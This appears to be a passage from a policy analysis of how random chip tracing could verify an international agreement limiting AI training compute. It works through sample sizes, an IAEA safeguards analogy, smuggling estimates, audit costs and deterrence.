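|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 598 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 5,000 | 0.025% | 11,982 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 59,914 |

How much a cheat can do with hidden chips depends on how many there are and how long they stay hidden. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would halt progress towards superintelligence, bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. By their estimate, 10,000 H100s could do that much computing in a little over a day, 1,000 in 12 days, 100 in about four months and 16 in two years.

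A cheat can therefore use many chips briefly or a few chips for a long time. If the auditor spreads the draws evenly over the year, the chance of detection depends on the total chip-years used (a chip-year is one H100 running for one year), not on how the cheat divides them between chips and time. For example, only a twelfth of the year's draws can find 12,000 chips that run for one month, while every draw can find 1,000 chips that run all year but is a twelfth as likely to pick one. If the auditor makes R traces a year from a stock of N chips, the chance that none of them lands on a run of C chip-years is about e^(−RC/N). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3N/C traces a year.

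| Operations in the forbidden run | H100 chip-years | Traces a year for a 95% chance of drawing one of its chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 32 | 1,900,000 |
| 10^25 | 320 | 190,000 |
| 10^26 | 3,200 | 19,000 |
| 10^27 | 32,000 | 1,900 |

These figures assume that the cheat hides the chips only while the run lasts. Chips that stay hidden longer are easier to catch. Even so, the auditor can't enforce a limit of 10^24 operations by tracing, because that would require tracing almost a tenth of the world's chips every year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. The auditor would need about 470,000 traces a year to have a 95% chance of drawing a chip from a secret run of that size.

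The auditor may also draw a chip too late to stop the run. A cheat with 100,000 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days, probably before an inspector had followed the paperwork. But sites of that size are the easiest to find by other means. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. Tracing is more useful against smaller sites, or a large stock scattered among them.

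Any target will also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. Epoch AI found that the world's computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If both trends continued, the number of traces needed to guard against the same capability would rise nearly eightfold a year, from 5,990 to about 47,000 after one year and 364,000 after two. A single discovery could make it rise faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. This is one reason the draft agreement also restricts research into AI algorithms.

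### How nuclear inspectors choose

The IAEA starts from the amount of material needed for a bomb. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The agency then chooses how likely its inspectors should be to notice if that much went missing. It uses 90% for a high probability of detection, 50% for a medium one and 20% for a low one. The sample size is

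n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

where N is the number of items in the store, x is the amount of material in each, M is the significant quantity and β is the accepted chance of missing the loss.

Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, and a thief needs to empty only four. Inspectors have to check 438 containers for a 90% chance of opening at least one of the four, 160 for a 50% chance, and 55 for a 20% chance.

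The same formula works for chips, with x as one chip and M as the number of chips that would matter. If M is 10,000, N is 20 million and β is 5%, the auditor needs about 5,990 traces, or 0.03% of the stock. The nuclear inspectors have to check almost half of their store. A chip audit can check a much smaller fraction because a serious violation takes thousands of chips, while four containers are enough for a bomb.

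The IAEA also sets deadlines for detection. For plutonium that is nearly ready for use in a weapon, it aims to detect a loss within about a month. To set its own deadline, a chip inspectorate would need to know how long a forbidden training run takes. It would also need to revise its significant quantity regularly, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not.

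The confidence level affects the cost less than M does. For 10,000 hidden chips, 90% confidence takes 4,605 traces and 99% takes 9,209. One audit can also test for hidden stocks of several sizes. An audit of 5,990 sound traces has a 95% chance of finding a hidden stock of 10,000 chips, a 78% chance of finding 5,000, a 50% chance of finding about 2,300 and a 26% chance of finding 1,000. If the inspectorate published all of these figures, governments that worry about stocks of different sizes could use the same audit.

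The IAEA's high probability of detection in Iraq's declared stores did not help, because the weapons programme was elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald note that the agency has since moved to a "state-level approach", which tailors inspections to everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities. A chip inspectorate could do the same, but sampling trusted countries less would loosen its worldwide bound.

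### Testing the audit against known smuggling

Estimates of past chip smuggling give a rough idea of how large an audit would have to be to find smuggled chips. These estimates come from indictments, news reports and sellers' listings, because nobody has drawn a random sample.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle and added chips that buyers had imported without a middleman, which gave about 700,000. The combined median was 660,000, or roughly 3% of the world's stock.

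The biggest uncertainty is what share of diversion has been detected. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. With no other adjustments, a detection rate of 80% would raise the 282,000 to about 350,000, and a rate of 10% would raise it to 2.8 million. A random audit would avoid this guess, because its draws don't depend on which smugglers have already attracted attention.

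In 2025, CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for the same year, but the two estimates are not independent, since Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. CNAS also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS (2023) had forecast that, in the best case for smugglers, about 4% of all AI chips made in 2025 could reach China.

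C4ADS (2026) counted only the chips it could identify in documents, so its totals are much smaller. Besides the 50 diverted shipments, it found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. It believes its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

If 3% of the world's stock were hidden, 99 sound traces would have a 95% chance of including at least one hidden chip. The same chance would require 206 traces if the hidden stock matched Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents, and 36 if it matched the high estimate of 1.6 million.

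Two cases make up 89% of the diversions that Epoch AI lists. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounts for about 111,000. If the allegations are right, 3,000 random draws would include about 21 chips from the Super Micro case and 17 from Megaspeed. The same audit would probably miss the 50 shipments that C4ADS found. If they contained 400 chips, it would have about a 6% chance of drawing at least one.

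### Why real traces might have missed them

An audit that samples a smuggled chip must still detect that it was smuggled. In the Super Micro case, inspectors allegedly visited the right site but mistook replicas for the real hardware. An auditor who made that mistake every time would have recorded 21 clean traces, even if some of the chips had been smuggled.

Megaspeed illustrates a different problem, which is how to count chips that an auditor can't finish tracing. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage or in a data centre that Nvidia didn't visit, so Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. If an auditor had drawn one of these chips and couldn't trace it, counting it as hidden would have exposed the gap, while replacing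 it with another draw would have concealed it. C4ADS also found that Megaspeed has a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China, but an auditor who checks only the location of chips has no reason to look into ownership.

An inspection can also miss smuggling because it is meant to check something else. The reported $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the chips as smuggled. An engineer checking the installation may not ask who owns the machines or whether they will stay there.

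An audit could have worked even with poor inspections. If inspections exposed only one hidden chip in five, 498 traces would still have had a 95% chance of finding smuggling that involved 3% of the stock. But the auditor would have needed a complete list of chips and access to resellers' records, and no inspectorate has had both.

Selling smuggled chips is also legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so the chips are not necessarily hidden from everyone. If the Chinese government joined an agreement and made owners declare their chips, inspectors could monitor many of the 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would then no longer count as covert compute.

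### The dispute over Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The project estimates that a well-run covert Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could gain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently.

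On today's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that range would be 20,000 to 280,000. The scenario has about 200 million by the start of 2029, so the range would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In a branch of the scenario that follows a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. If every trace were sound, an auditor would need 1,197 clean ones to rule out a share that large, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. So the main question is how dangerous the remaining chips would be.

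The project expects a secret stock of this size to support only slow progress, because computing power is a key driver of AI research. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to open AI research, roughly 200 times the secret stock. The project would let the number of chips grow but hold back new algorithms, since secret developers can copy an algorithm much more easily than they can obtain chips.

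Critics doubt the secret project would be so slow. In the scenario, it needs more than ten years to reach superintelligence, although the rest of the world was about a year away when the pause began. Plan A requires researchers to publish their work, so the secret project could read most of it. Another critic argues that a human brain may do no more computing than a single H100. On that view, hundreds of thousands of hidden chips are far more than a dangerous project would need, and the main obstacle is finding the right algorithm.

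A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and he would restrict what they may publish. If he is right, no audit of a few thousand chips could give useful protection. Another commenter replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a discovery alone. If so, a low bound on hidden chips would be valuable, but the 90% figure is uncertain, and a single efficient method would prove the first commenter right.

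Some readers worry less about secret projects because they think that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would be too frightened to break it, and that spies would probably discover a large project. These arguments are a reason to start with less suspicion, but they don't change how many hidden chips could exist despite a clean audit.

The right bound also depends on how much computing power others have. In Plan A, 100,000 secret chips would give a country little advantage over rivals that openly use many millions. If the world had dismantled its chip industry, the same 100,000 might be decisive. An agreement that lets AI computing grow can therefore reasonably limit the share of chips that are hidden, while one that halts development has to limit their number. Scher and colleagues, whose agreement would halt development, stress that the danger comes from the absolute number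 of unmonitored chips.

A limit on the hidden share of chips is cheaper to verify than a limit on their number, because the number of traces doesn't have to rise with the total stock. But it protects only against a secret project that gets ahead of its rivals. If 10,000 chips are enough to build something dangerous, they are still enough however many chips the rest of the world has.

### A limit of 16 chips

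The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, above which a training run would need approval, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

Random tracing can't certify that everyone is obeying this rule. The smallest illegal group has 17 H100s. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them from a world stock of 20 million chips, the auditor would need to trace about 3.2 million chips, or 16%.

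A limit on the total number of unmonitored chips also doesn't show how their owners have grouped them. Ten thousand chips could be in 625 separate, legal groups of 16 or in one illegal data centre. The draft counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, if a fast enough network connects them, or if they work together on a task. An inspector who reaches a sampled chip can check what is around it and what it is connected to, but that covers only one site.

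Scher and colleagues would instead rely on their search for existing chips. It would start with the largest sites on the first day, then reach groups of 1,000 chips by day 10, groups of 100 by day 100, and groups of 16 in the second year. International inspectors could examine samples of the sales data to check that a government had searched honestly.

Random tracing could then test whether the search had missed many chips. If 10,000 were still hidden, 5,990 sound traces would probably include at least one. If only a few groups of 17 remained, the traces would almost certainly find none of them, and the inspectors would have to depend on tips and intelligence.

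### What the audit would cost

No one seems to have published a cost for the whole audit. Avellar and Grunewald compared the costs of their methods by judgement, without a formal model. A rough calculation can show which parts would be expensive.

Five companies hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so about 71% of the draws will land on their chips. Suppose they have 100 sites between them, and everyone else's chips are spread evenly over 2,000 sites. Staff cost $1,000 a day. Checking the documents takes half a day for a chip at one of the five companies and four days for any other chip. Each site visit costs $15,000, which covers travel and six days of staff time, and each chip inspected adds $300.

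| Traces a year | Limit on hidden H100-equivalents if all are clean | Sites to visit | Total cost | Cost per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 20,000 | 810 | $17.5 million | $5,800 |
| 6,000 | 10,000 | 1,260 | $30 million | $5,000 |
| 12,000 | 5,000 | 1,750 | $48 million | $4,000 |
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 2,100 | $140 million | $2,300 |

Twenty times as many traces cost only eight times as much, because more of them fall on sites that inspectors are already visiting. In the audit of 6,000 traces, about 43 drawn chips are at each of the five companies' sites, and most of the other sites on the route have only one or two. Visits to those smaller sites make up more than half the total cost.

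Housing chips in fewer facilities would therefore save a lot of money. If all the world's chips were in 200 sites, the cost of 6,000 traces would fall from $30 million to about $14 million, even if the paperwork took as long as before. The draft agreement would let inspectors require owners to consolidate their chips, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with international flights.

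These figures leave out the cost of building the list, counting chips at the factories and investigating failures. They also depend on resellers cooperating. If checking the documents for a resold chip took 12 days instead of 4, the audit of 6,000 traces would cost about $44 million.

Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 20 million H100s would cost about $625 billion. An audit costing $30 million a year would add $1.50 per chip. Chip makers could pay for it with a fee that buyers would hardly notice.

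The same amount is large for the Bureau of Industry and Security. In 2025, CNAS put the bureau's annual budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for export enforcement. The audit of 6,000 traces would use more than half of the enforcement money. It would also require about 85 full-time staff and 1,260 site visits a year. The bureau now makes about 1,500 checks a year on all kinds of goods.

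The bureau's budget may grow, since the White House asked for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the larger amount would fully close the gap between the bureau's work and its resources, which they also blame on outdated technology. They propose that exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the checking. Whatever its budget, the bureau would struggle to see foreign resellers' records and sites without help from the resellers' governments.

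CNAS argues that more enforcement could pay for itself. It estimates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. One such penalty would pay for more than six years of the 6,000-trace audit, if the government could collect it.

### Deterring cheats and reassuring rivals

A small audit may deter smuggling even if it can't certify that there is none. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a rule from Aumann and Lindell's work on cryptography, under which cheating is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss from being caught.

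Suppose a smuggler could make $40 million by hiding 2,400 H100s and would pay $200 million if caught. A 20% chance of detection would then reduce the expected profit to zero. With a stock of 20 million chips, the auditor needs 1,860 sound traces to reach that 20% chance, compared with about 25,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 2,400.

Deterrence also depends on whether the smuggler expects to pay the penalty. If he thinks a shell company and a friendly government reduce his chance of paying to one in four, the expected cost of being caught falls to $50 million. Deterring him then requires an 80% chance of detection, which takes about 13,400 traces. If he puts the chance of paying below one in five, no audit can deter him. Helping foreign courts collect fines might therefore do more good than tracing another 10,000 chips.

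Governments are harder to deter than smugglers because they may expect to gain much more from cheating. A government that believes secret AI development would bring a lasting military advantage might accept a high risk of sanctions. It might also expect to escape blame, since one missing chip doesn't prove who took it. The penalty for being caught depends on how other governments would respond to a failed trace, so the agreement should specify that response in advance.

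The IAEA's standard inspection agreement is meant both to detect diversion in time and to deter it through the risk of early detection. For chips, these two aims can require very different sample sizes. After 1,860 clean traces, as many as 32,000 H100-equivalents could still be hidden at 95% confidence. That audit might discourage a smuggler with 2,400 chips to sell, but a government that fears a hidden stock of 10,000 would still want the other 4,130 traces.
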